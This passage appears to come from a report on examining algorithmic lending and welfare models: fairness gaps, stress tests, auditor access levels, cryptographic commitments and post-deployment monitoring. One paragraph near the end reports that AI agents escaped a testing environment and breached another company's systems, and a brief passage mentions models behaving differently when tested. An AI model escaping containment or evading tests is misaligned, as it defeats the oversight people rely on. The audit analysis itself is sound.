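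Suppose a lender trains 50 models, and each would approve 80% of group A and 70% of group B in the full population. The lender measures each model's gap on 200 people from each group, which gives a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points. If the 50 measurements were independent, the smallest would typically be close to zero, although every model has a true gap of 10 points. In practice, the lender would test all the models on the same people, and the models would resemble each other, so the smallest measured gap would typically understate the true gap by less.

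Black and colleagues showed this problem with the Boston mortgage records. They trained four kinds of model with software designed to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates, and repeated this with ten random divisions of the records into training and test data. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20 points, while the other models averaged 9 to 11. But in one of the ten divisions, its gap was only 6.7 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 8.4 to 12.8. A lender that reported only that division could present logistic regression as the fairest of the four.

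This demonstration involves choosing a lucky test sample, which is slightly different from a lender searching many models on one sample. It also doesn't show how often firms do either. The automated searches in the FinRegLab project kept their advantage fairly well on new applicants, so searching for fairer models can produce real improvements.

Black and colleagues also tested models on people from a different place. They trained one set of models on mortgage applicants from Suffolk County and tested them on applicants from more rural parts of the Boston area. They trained another set on census income data from California and tested them on data from Tennessee. The table gives the gap between men and women in percentage points.

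| Model | Suffolk County | Rural areas | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 11.5 |

(A support vector machine draws a boundary between the two outcomes.) The gap grew in all eight comparisons, and in both places the model that looked fairest locally was not the fairest elsewhere. In the earlier simulation by Gillis and Spiess, the rural areas had smaller racial differences than Suffolk County, so the same population can be an easy test for one kind of disparity and a hard test for another.

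Black and colleagues first propose treating fairness figures as carefully as accuracy figures. Firms should measure fairness on many different splits of the data and report a range, register their testing procedure in advance, and record every analysis they try. Vendors should give buyers an easy way to test a model on their own data. Regulators could run discrimination stress tests on populations hidden from developers and replace those populations regularly, since developers can eventually overfit even to data they never see.

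Repeated divisions and hidden samples guard against lucky results, but dividing the Suffolk County records a thousand times would not have revealed the 31-point gap in the rural areas. An examiner can find such a gap only with data from the places where the firm will use the model.

### Amsterdam's welfare model before and during its pilot

Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check on recent welfare applications before using it on real cases, but its results still changed when it was used on those cases. The model was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which applications to send to investigators. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. The city chose a type of model designed to be easy to interpret and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs that did not include sex, age or nationality.

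Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs what happened from the city's code and from results the city calculated on its private data. In a trial, the model scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city wanted to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. When the trial showed a bias against migrants, the city retrained the model with different weights on the past cases, so that errors by people with non-Western nationalities counted for less.

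The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that after this change, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The City of Amsterdam wrote in a public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications.

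| | Trial run, original model | Before the pilot, reweighted model | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Almost equal | Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged |
| Sex | Men 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Gap remained | Women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged |
| Compared with caseworkers | More biased overall | More accurate | More investigations, and no better at finding errors |

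The training data may explain the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in it were labelled as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data will tend to overstate risk once it is deployed. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have fitted the earlier data too closely, or the mix of applicants may have changed. Chance could also have contributed. Suppose the pilot had equal numbers of men and women and wrongly flagged about 15% of applicants, which is close to the published rates for the original model. A 22% difference between the sexes would then be about 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference. If the pilot wrongly flagged 30%, the difference would be about 2.6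 standard errors and much harder to attribute to chance.

Human judgement also affected the results, because investigators decided whether each flag was wrong, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. Investigators may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. The Pulitzer Center describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications in parallel with the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced them. If it had, the city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same cases.

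Reweighting had a side effect on parents that the city had not tested for. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than other applicants to be flagged, and that the correction for nationality widened this gap.

Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023. City staff had wanted another year to test and refine the model, and with only three months of results they could not tell a lasting bias from a temporary one. The city went back to using caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

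### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Financial regulators have a longer record of forecasts to check. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are American companies that buy and guarantee mortgages, and by mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, tested every quarter whether they could survive ten years of bad conditions. When both first passed, the regulator's director called the test "a success". Both companies held far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

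Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. The regulator had trained its default model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never retrained it.

They first gave this model the true path of house prices and interest rates, so that a wrong scenario could not explain its errors. It still predicted that about 0.5% of mortgages would default within two years, but the actual figure was 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Retraining the model every quarter on recent loans cut the error after 2006 by about half. In the data from before 2000, borrowers with loans worth over 90% of the home's value were about four times as likely to default as those with loans below 60%. By the end of 2008, they were about 16 times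 as likely. The regulator's model was a fixed rule trained on old loans, so a lender that uses its own model for years without retraining it runs the same risk.

The scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages are most likely to default, and then fell 11% from their peak. Actual prices fell 18%. With the original model and scenario, projected losses did not exceed the legal minimum capital for this risk until the third quarter of 2008, when the companies collapsed. With a retrained model, more inputs and the actual fall in prices, projected losses would have exceeded that minimum in the second half of 2006.

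That last calculation relies on hindsight, since hardly anyone in 2006 expected such a fall. Frame and colleagues do not blame the regulator for failing to predict it, because a scenario harsh enough to rule out every failure could cost more than it saves. It is fairer to criticize the regulator, as they also do, for assuming rising prices at the start and for not updating its model when the data to do so already existed.

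Even a better model would have judged the companies sound until shortly before the crisis, because the test covered only mortgages they already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Officials had decided that adding future business was not worth the trouble, since they would have had to guess how many loans the companies would buy and how risky those loans would be. A stress test of a lending model has the same weakness if it uses last year's applicants and the lender then expands into a riskier market.

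The law required the regulator to publish enough detail for anyone to reproduce the test. Frame and colleagues explain that this made the test cumbersome to change and would have let the companies take risks that the published model did not capture. The regulator was also short of money and politically weaker than the companies it supervised. The Federal Reserve's new plan to invite comment on its models every year could similarly let banks take risks that the models miss, although a yearly review also gives the Fed a regular chance to update them.

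### Have bank stress tests become more accurate?

Early European bank stress tests also missed some conspicuous problems. DW's *Stress tests* (2010) recounts that no Irish bank failed the July 2010 test, yet the Irish government was soon struggling with the cost of rescuing its banks. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011), that test marked down the government bonds that banks held for trading but not the much larger amounts they held in their main lending business.

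The next year the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia nearly collapsed less than 12 weeks after passing a stress test. City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reports that the scenario had not included a government default, and that the head of the European Banking Authority conceded the treatment of government debt had been a problem. The European Commission defended the test by saying that conditions had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This is a poor defence, because a stress test should show what happens when conditions get worse.

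Well-known failures are a biased sample, since a correct forecast that a bank will survive rarely makes the news. Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017), in *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, evaluated the 2014 European test more systematically. The test projected losses for a hypothetical recession that never happened, so they used the published projections to estimate how strongly each bank's losses would respond to growth, inflation and unemployment. They then put in the actual economic figures and compared the predicted losses with the real ones.

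The predictions were informative and, on average, neither too high nor too low. The 2011 test was of lower quality. There was also some evidence that the 2014 test underestimated how exposed banks were in countries with already weak banking systems, where regulators most need the test to be accurate. Because the severe scenario did not occur, we can learn little from the comparison about how accurate the projections would be in a crisis.

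A test can also become less accurate as firms repeat it. In European stress tests, banks project their losses with their own models, under common rules. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs compared the 2014 and 2016 tests and separated the effect of changed models from the effect of changed loans and scenarios. The new models reduced projected losses most at the banks whose projected losses would have risen most under their old models.

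## How can an examiner rely on what the firm provides?

European banks project their own losses in stress tests, so the results depend on models the banks chose. An examiner of a lending model has a similar problem whenever the lender supplies the evidence. Explanations and test data a firm selects can give a false picture of its model, even if nobody intends to mislead. More access would help, but firms want to protect their trade secrets and their customers' personal data.

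### What each level of access allows

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which an auditor can only query a system and observe its outputs, from white-box access, which adds the model's parameters and intermediate calculations. The paper uses a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for access to code, documents and data. A bank examiner might get these kinds of access in four combinations.

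| What the examiner gets | What the examiner can establish | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the firm's account is complete and consistent, but not whether it is true | Only what it writes down |
| Queries to the model | How the model scores the people tested, and the gap between groups | Scores, which can reveal something about the model if there are enough of them |
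| Queries and a list of inputs | Also whether the inputs act as proxies | Its data sources and the way it calculates each input |
| The model, training program and training data | Also how the firm built the model, and how it behaves under any test | Its trade secrets and its customers' records |

Even queries carry some risk for the firm. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that people have used ordinary query access to work out features of a model and extract training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) identifies lower security risk as the main benefit of giving outsiders no access before release.

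How much access an examiner needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained over a thousand small classifiers and built automated auditors to estimate the gap between two groups in each one. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the auditors' average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, if the auditor's own software was powerful enough. Seeing the classifier's internal calculations cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

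The results were very different when the auditor had to tell whether a firm had reported the model's real answer to a query. With only yes-or-no predictions, the auditor did no better than chance, however many queries it made. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, seeing the model's raw scores improved the auditor's result by 0.08 on average, and seeing its internal calculations added about another 0.11. The test used tiny networks with five inputs, so the exact figures won't carry over to a lender's model. But an examiner who can only query a model should at least ask for the score behind each decision.

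### A bank that keeps its model private

*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes how a bank could convince a regulator that its model is fair without handing over the model. The bank discloses what data it collects, which inputs the model uses and how it calculates them. It also lets the regulator query the model. The bank can ask the regulator to allow inputs that correlate with a sensitive characteristic, as salary does with gender, but it has to show a business need for them.

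The regulator then makes four checks:

1. It takes a sample of applications and confirms that the bank obtained the data and calculated the inputs as it said.
2. It tests whether any inputs that it has not allowed act as proxies.
3. It changes the sensitive characteristics in an applicant's data, recalculates the inputs while holding the allowed ones fixed, and confirms that the decision stays the same.
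4. It runs real applications through the model and compares the results with the decisions the bank made. A mismatch suggests that the bank is using inputs it did not declare.

The regulator can run the fourth check only after the bank has made some decisions. It can run the other checks first on the bank's training data, then periodically on real applicants.

For the proxy check, let $X$ be a sensitive characteristic, $A$ the allowed inputs and $Y$ other inputs. The bank passes if, for every combination common enough to measure,

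$$\frac{\left|\Pr(X=x \mid A=a)-\Pr(X=x \mid Y=y,\,A=a)\right|}{\mathrm{sd}(X)}<\epsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{sd}(X)$ is the standard deviation of the characteristic, and the regulator sets the tolerance $\epsilon$. The condition means that the other inputs must add almost no information about group membership beyond what the allowed inputs already provide.

Chockler and Halpern use pet ownership to show why the regulator must look at inputs together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has 100 female and 100 male applicants, and half of each group own a pet. Pet ownership alone doesn't help predict gender. But suppose 60 of the 100 low-paid applicants are women, and 30 of the 40 low-paid applicants with pets are women. Learning that a low-paid applicant has a pet then raises the probability that the applicant is a woman from 60% to 75%. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the left side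 of the formula is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, and the bank fails if the tolerance is 0.1.

This arrangement protects the model's weights and structure, but it has other drawbacks. The bank has to ask every applicant for the sensitive characteristics. The regulator has to decide which inputs to allow, and this is as difficult as deciding who is similarly situated in a stress test. And the bank may have better software than the regulator, so its model could use a correlation that the regulator's proxy check misses.

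No regulator could check every possible applicant, and Chockler and Halpern prove that certifying a system for all of them is computationally hard in general. Checking one real applicant is quick, because there are few sensitive characteristics to change. In practice, the certificate covers the applicants in the sample and extends to others only as far as they resemble those sampled.

### Test cases with known answers

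A regulator can avoid relying on the firm's test data by holding its own confidential data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the firm finalize its model first and that the auditor then test it on fresh data, independent of both the model and its training data. The result then holds for people like those in the sample, within the usual sampling error. If the model runs on the firm's computers, though, the firm sees the test records, so the regulator should draw new ones for the next test.

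The regulator still needs some reason to believe the firm's answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has independently collected cases with known right answers. The auditor sends these cases to the firm, measures the gap between groups in the replies, and counts the wrong answers. If the gap is small but the replies contain more errors than a competent model would make, the auditor suspects that customers are getting different answers from the ones the auditor received.

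Suppose the auditor has 500 cases from each of two groups, and the right answer is approval for 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Any set of replies with equal approval rates for the two groups must be wrong in at least 100 of the 1,000 cases. A 10% error rate stands out if good models get only 5% of such cases wrong, but not if they get 20% wrong.

The safeguard depends on two assumptions. The auditor's cases must stay private, because a firm that knows them can always appear both fair and honest, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove. An honest firm's model must also be accurate enough to stay under the error limit. The second assumption could be unfair to a lender that has deliberately given up some accuracy to narrow its gap, as the regulator in Blattner and colleagues' theory wants. The method also detects nothing if the right answers show no gap.

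Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities and on American census records, using up to 5,000 cases. When the task was to tell whether a person was smiling, the amount of unfairness that could go undetected fell to zero as the number of cases grew. Some could still go undetected in the other three experiments, including both that predicted employment. Predicting loan default is probably more like predicting employment than recognizing a smile, because even the best models are often wrong. A lending regulator would also struggle to learn whether people refused by every lender would have repaid.

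### Fixing the explanation method in advance

A refusal usually has many valid counterfactual explanations, so anyone who reports one has chosen among them. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the standard for choosing, such as changing the fewest facts.

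With the full code, model, data and random seeds, their auditor could sometimes detect this by rerunning the procedure and checking that each reported explanation ranked first. In one test, checking the explanations for ten people found nothing wrong, but checking those for 100 people found eight that were not the best available. With less access, the auditor could not tell selection from chance, because changing the random seed often altered the explanations as much as selection did. With only the explanations themselves, detection was practically impossible.

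Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the firm's choices beforehand with a specification that names the model, the explanation method, the ranking rule and the random seeds. It should also limit the search by number of steps, because a time limit would let a faster computer search further. Anyone who reruns the procedure should then get the same explanations. The firm could still have tried several procedures before declaring one, so it is safer for a regulator or an industry standard to set the procedure. An examiner who can query the model can also generate explanations independently.

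An examiner can also check explanations that rank inputs by importance using AXE, which measures how well the named inputs predict the model's decisions. Rawal and colleagues tested whether AXE could tell correct explanations from misleading ones, using data about credit and criminal justice. It gave the correct explanation the higher score in all ten tests. Two older measures, which work by altering inputs, failed half the time.

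Ten successes are encouraging but not conclusive, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in four, even if the tests were independent. Each test also had a single decisive input, whereas real credit models combine hundreds. AXE needs real records and the model's actual decisions about them, so the examiner should supply the records and run the model.

### Is the examined model the one in use?

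All these safeguards concern the model that the examiner sees. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how different the deployed model could be if the firm only had to keep the same decisions for the people in the audit. They prove that the gap between groups could grow by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if reversed, $B$ is the number of people audited and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. Take 1,000 applicants in two groups of 500, and a model that approves half of each. Then $N$ is 500, and after an audit of 200 people the gap could still grow by 60 percentage points. This is a worst case, in which the firm can use any rule at all. The gap grew less in experiments with ordinary kinds of model, and larger audits reduced the growth without eliminating it.

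The simplest remedy is a version record. The firm stores an exact copy of each version, and the examiner keeps either a copy or a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. The examiner can later rerun a sample of logged decisions through the stored copy and look for differences. This works if the logs are complete and genuine, which the examiner can partly check by comparing them with the decisions customers received.

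A firm that won't hand over a copy of its model can instead publish a **cryptographic commitment**, a short code calculated from the model and a random number. As Luck and colleagues explain, the code reveals nothing about the model, and the firm can't feasibly find a different model that fits it.

The firm can then use a **zero-knowledge proof** to show that the committed model produced a particular result. This kind of proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an example from Luck and colleagues, an insurance company proves to a customer that the certified model decided their claim, while keeping the model private.

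These proofs already take little computing time for small models. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, tested a credit-risk network with 7,800 parameters on a single workstation. Proving one result took 0.7 seconds and checking the proof took 0.15 seconds. Image classifiers with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters needed just under eight seconds per proof.

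Large language models cost far more:

- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper proposes an alternative that takes about 0.01 seconds to check, but it replaces the cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones.
- *zkComposer* (2026) measured 148 seconds to prove an output of 64 tokens, or word pieces, with an existing system. Generating the output took less than 0.1 seconds on the same 192-core machine.
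- *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, reports 16 to 131 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. These times include only the operations that its method covers.

A lender wouldn't have to prove which model it used for every decision. If it used a different model for 5% of applicants, a random sample of 100 decisions would include at least one made by that model more than 99% of the time. The examiner should choose the sample after the lender has issued the decisions.

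A proof about the committed model doesn't show that the firm uses that model for its customers, a problem Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. The examiner can close this gap by asking for proofs of decisions that customers received, or by using protected hardware that reports which program is running. The proof also applies to a slightly rounded version of the model, so a score very close to the cut-off could fall on the other side. Even an exact match between the committed and deployed models is little help if the model behaves differently when tested, as the software in Volkswagen's cars did before the emissions scandal of 2015.

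### When does a changed model need a new examination?

In Scaramuzza and colleagues' system, any change to a committed model, even a recalibration, invalidates the earlier proofs. The examiner can therefore tell that the model has changed, but not whether the change matters. D'Amour and colleagues' results showed that a retrained model needs new stress tests. A new input or approval cut-off can also change who gets a loan.

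For a small repair, the examiner could run the old and new versions on the same confidential test population. If none of 10,000 decisions changes, the examiner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 would change among similar people. The assurance is weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the sample, the examiner can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of its decisions would change. Many small updates can add up, so the examiner should compare each new version with the last one that had a full examination.

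A model can need a new examination even if it hasn't changed, for instance when the lender starts serving different customers or the law changes. Chockler and Halpern give an example in which a model that used to pass starts to fail after a regulator relaxes its rules. The model approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. All the women have low salaries and low impulsivity, and all the men have high salaries and high impulsivity, so the model approves everyone, and changing an applicant's gender doesn't change the decision.

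Suppose the regulator now allows salary as an input. The test must hold a woman's salary at its low value while changing her gender. Her impulsivity then becomes high, and the model refuses her.

### Who appoints and pays the examiner?

A firm that appoints and pays its own auditor can replace one who reports problems, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. A regulator could weaken that incentive by appointing the auditors itself and paying them from a charge on all the firms it supervises.

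More independent examiners often have less access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that a company's internal teams have the deepest technical access, while external researchers often have to rely on queries. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar choice between a few evaluators embedded in a company, who see a lot, and more outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers of the most advanced AI systems decide what access outsiders get, and that access rarely includes training data or model internals.

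Independent researchers may also depend on the firm for their data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that a programme through which Meta shared data with scientists suffered a major setback when inconsistencies in the data were discovered.

A firm can tightly restrict an external investigation. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. These restrictions are not evidence that the researchers softened their findings, but they would seriously weaken an examination before deployment. An auditor's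 contract should therefore guarantee the right to choose the questions, query the model and publish the conclusions without the firm's approval.

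## When is examination before deployment better than an audit afterwards?

Examining a model before deployment requires skilled staff and a level of access that firms are often reluctant to give. A regulator could instead let lenders deploy any model, then punish those whose loans turn out badly. Gillis and colleagues compare the two approaches in a worked example with one lender, one regulator and an uncertain economy.

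### Five policies for one lender

The lender chooses among the three rules from the earlier example about explainers: a risky one that lends to many people, a conservative one that lends only to very safe borrowers, and a noisy, imprecise one. The economy then turns out strong or weak. The table shows the lender's profit and the regulator's payoff, which measures how good the result is from the regulator's point of view.

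| Rule | Lender, strong economy | Lender, weak economy | Regulator, strong economy | Regulator, weak economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Imprecise | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before choosing, the lender gets a signal about the economy from its training data. The signal is encouraging three times in four, in which case the economy will be strong with probability two-thirds. Otherwise the signal is discouraging, and the economy is certain to be weak. Overall, the economy is strong half the time.

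The lender always expects to earn most from the risky rule. After an encouraging signal, the regulator also wants the risky rule, because its average payoff is 3, compared with 2 for the conservative rule. They disagree only after a discouraging signal, when the regulator wants the conservative rule.

With no regulation, the lender always uses the risky rule. The lender earns 6 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 4, and the regulator's average is 2. If the regulator bans the risky rule in advance, the lender always uses the conservative one. The lender's profit falls to 2.5, and the regulator still gets 2 because the lending lost in good times cancels the harm avoided in bad times.

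The regulator could also punish bad results, which here come from the risky rule in a weak economy or the imprecise rule in any economy. Suppose the punishment, such as exclusion from future business, leaves the lender with a payoff of −6. After an encouraging signal, the risky rule brings the lender an average of ⅔ × 6 − ⅓ × 6 = 2, while the conservative rule brings 3. The lender therefore chooses the conservative rule whatever the signal, and the results are the same as under the ban.

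If the regulator examines the model and the training data before deployment, it can allow the risky rule after an encouraging signal and require the conservative rule after a discouraging one. This raises its average payoff to ½ × 5 − ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2.75, minus the cost of the examination, *c*. The lender earns 3.75.

Finally, the regulator can set the same standard but check it only when the lender has used the risky rule and the economy has turned out weak. It then looks back at what the lender knew. A lender that had an encouraging signal keeps its profit, and one that ignored a discouraging signal ends up with −6. The lender therefore obeys the standard, and the regulator pays for an examination only one time in four.

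| Policy | Regulator | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky rule | 2 | 2.5 |
| Punishment for bad results | 2 | 2.5 |
| Examination before deployment | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
| Same standard, checked only after a bad result | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

Examination before deployment is worth its cost if *c* is below 0.75. The later check is worth its cost if *c* is below 3, assuming that noticing a bad result costs nothing.

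### Would a smaller penalty do as well?

Punishing bad results does poorly in this comparison because the penalty is too harsh. If a bad result instead left the lender with zero profit, the lender would choose the rule the regulator wants in each case. After an encouraging signal, the risky rule brings an average of 4 and the conservative rule 3, so the lender chooses the risky rule. After a discouraging signal, the risky rule brings 0 and the conservative rule 1, so the lender chooses the conservative rule. The regulator gets 2.75 without examining anything.

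With a well-chosen penalty, the regulator does better than under either policy that involves an examination. The penalty doesn't have to be precise, because any penalty that leaves the lender with between −3 and 1 has the same effect. The lender earns 3.25 instead of the 3.75 it would earn under examination, because one time in four it follows an encouraging signal, the economy turns out to be weak, and it loses a profit of 2 through bad luck.

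Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a lighter penalty would work here. They add that, more generally, a regulator able to impose any penalty could align the lender's interests with its own from results alone, by charging the lender the difference between the lender's profit and the regulator's payoff. But the regulator would have to measure both, and the lender would have to be able to pay.

### When penalties don't deter

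Now suppose that a discouraging signal leaves a 40% chance of a strong economy. The regulator still prefers the conservative rule after that signal, with a payoff of 2 against 1.4 for the risky rule. Suppose also that the lender has limited liability and few assets, so the worst the regulator can do is take away its profit. The lender then earns 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 on average from the risky rule and 2.2 from the conservative rule. It chooses the risky rule because it keeps the gains in a strong economy and loses little in a weak one.

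Checking the lender's conduct after a bad result fails here for the same reason. A lender that broke the standard faces a penalty only if the economy turns out weak, and then loses only its profit. Examination before deployment still works because it doesn't rely on a penalty.

If the lender does have assets to lose, checking its conduct afterwards has an advantage over punishing bad results. The penalty can be severe without deterring careful lenders, because a lender that followed the standard doesn't pay it. In the original example, a profit of −6 for every bad result made the lender give up the risky rule even when the regulator wanted the rule used, whereas a profit of −6 for breaking the standard did not. This advantage shrinks if examiners make mistakes, because careful lenders then risk the penalty too.

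Penalties also can't deter a mistake that the firm doesn't know it is making. The lender in the example knows which rule it is choosing, but the builder of a pneumonia model may not know that the model fails on another make of scanner. The threat of a fine might lead the builder to test more, but somebody still has to run the test before the model is used on patients.

Irreversible harm is another reason to check early. A fine does not help a patient whose cancer a model missed, whereas a lender can refund an unfair fee. Very serious harm can also make an outright ban the better choice. If the regulator's loss from the risky rule in a weak economy were more than 4, instead of 1, it would prefer the conservative rule after either signal. An examination would then not change its choice, and a ban would take fewer resources.

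### Costs, surprises and available penalties

Monitoring for bad results usually costs money too. If monitoring costs *m*, an examination costs *c*, and a share *δ* of models trigger an examination, the late check costs *m* + *δc* per model on average. Suppose an examination costs $100,000, monitoring costs $20,000, and one model in four triggers an examination. The late check then costs an average of $45,000 per model. If nine in ten models trigger one, it costs $110,000, and the regulator would spend less by examining every model at the start.

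Whether to examine a model before deployment also depends on how similar the training and deployment data are. When they are very similar, results after deployment mostly reflect the model the firm chose, so Gillis and colleagues suggest that punishing bad results may be enough if the penalties are effective. When conditions could change a lot, punishing bad results would often mean punishing firms for bad luck, so the regulator should judge the choice of model instead, and before deployment if penalties are weak.

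When changing conditions make results a poor guide to the firm's conduct, they also make a test before deployment a poor forecast of those results. An examiner might reasonably approve a model that then does badly in a recession. The approval shows that the lender made a defensible choice, but the regulator still has to find out what is happening to borrowers.

Gillis and colleagues leave open how a regulator with a small budget should choose which firms to audit. Suppose a small lender with 1,000 applicants has a 50% chance of breaking the rules, and a large one with 100,000 applicants has a 5% chance. If a violation affects every applicant, the expected number of people affected is 500 at the small lender and 5,000 at the large one. The large lender may therefore be the better one to audit, even though it is less likely to break the rules.

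### Faults that appear only in use

Some problems arise from how people use a model's recommendations. Suppose a model recommends approving 70% of the applicants in each of two groups, and a stress test shows no gap. If loan officers then overturn one in ten of the recommended refusals for group A and none for group B, the actual approval rates are 73% and 70%. An auditor can find this gap in the lender's decision records, but not by running the model.

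Decisions based on a model can also change the data it is later applied to, or that its successor is trained on. If investigators use a fraud model and search mainly in one district, they will find more fraud there than elsewhere, partly because they searched there more. A new model trained on those cases will rate the district as riskier still. Loan applicants also adapt, for example by moving debts between accounts once they learn what a lender looks at.

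The systems that feed data to the model can break as well. A lender's software might stop matching applicants to their bank records and fill in zero for each missing balance. The model would be the same one the examiner approved, but it would refuse people because of the faulty lookup.

An audit after deployment can immediately measure some things, such as the gap in approval rates, but establishing whether the decisions were right is much harder.

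### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 665 of them repay. An auditor can't tell from the lender's records what share of the applicants who would have repaid were refused, because the records don't show how many of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid. If 90 would have, the lender refused 90 out of 755, or 12%. If 240 would have, it refused 240 out of 905, or 27%.

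More monitoring of the same kind won't show whether the people refused would have repaid. To find out, the lender could approve a random sample of the people its model would refuse. A sample of 100 would let it estimate the share who repay to within about 10 percentage points. But it would lose money on the defaults, and some borrowers would take on debts they can't repay. Amsterdam's welfare model had a similar problem with the applications it didn't flag, since investigators learn nothing about errors in applications that nobody flags.

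A lender has to wait to learn how its loans turn out. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a loan default may appear only months after the decision, and that fraud may come to light only when an investigator or a customer reports it. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month and counts defaults over two years will have made about 24,000 loans before it has full results for the first month. Early defaults can give some warning, but by then bad loans will already have hurt some borrowers.

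### Monitoring without outcomes

While they wait, engineers usually watch the model's inputs and raise an alert when they change, such as when average income falls or more values are missing. According to earlier work that Leest and colleagues cite, these alerts are only weakly related to losses in performance. The damage also depends on how much the changed input affects the predictions, so a small change may do more damage than a large one.

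The cause of a change in the data also matters, and different causes can look the same in the records. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening time drops, people may be listening less, in which case more of them are likely to leave. Or the service may have failed to match some subscribers to their listening records and filled in zero, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before.

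Standard methods estimate current performance from older records with known outcomes, and each assumes one of these causes. Reweighting assumes the population changed, so it counts older records more heavily if they resemble current ones. Matching assumes only the recording changed, so it pairs each current record with an older one and uses the older one's outcome. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged subscribers who leave with the share of leavers the model flags.

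| What really changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error with reweighting | Error with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong or only partly right, the engineers would have done better to assume that nothing had changed.

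Leest and colleagues propose using logs from the data system to separate the two causes:

1. Engineers check the logs to find out which data operations changed, such as a lookup that now fails for many people or a table that has stopped updating.
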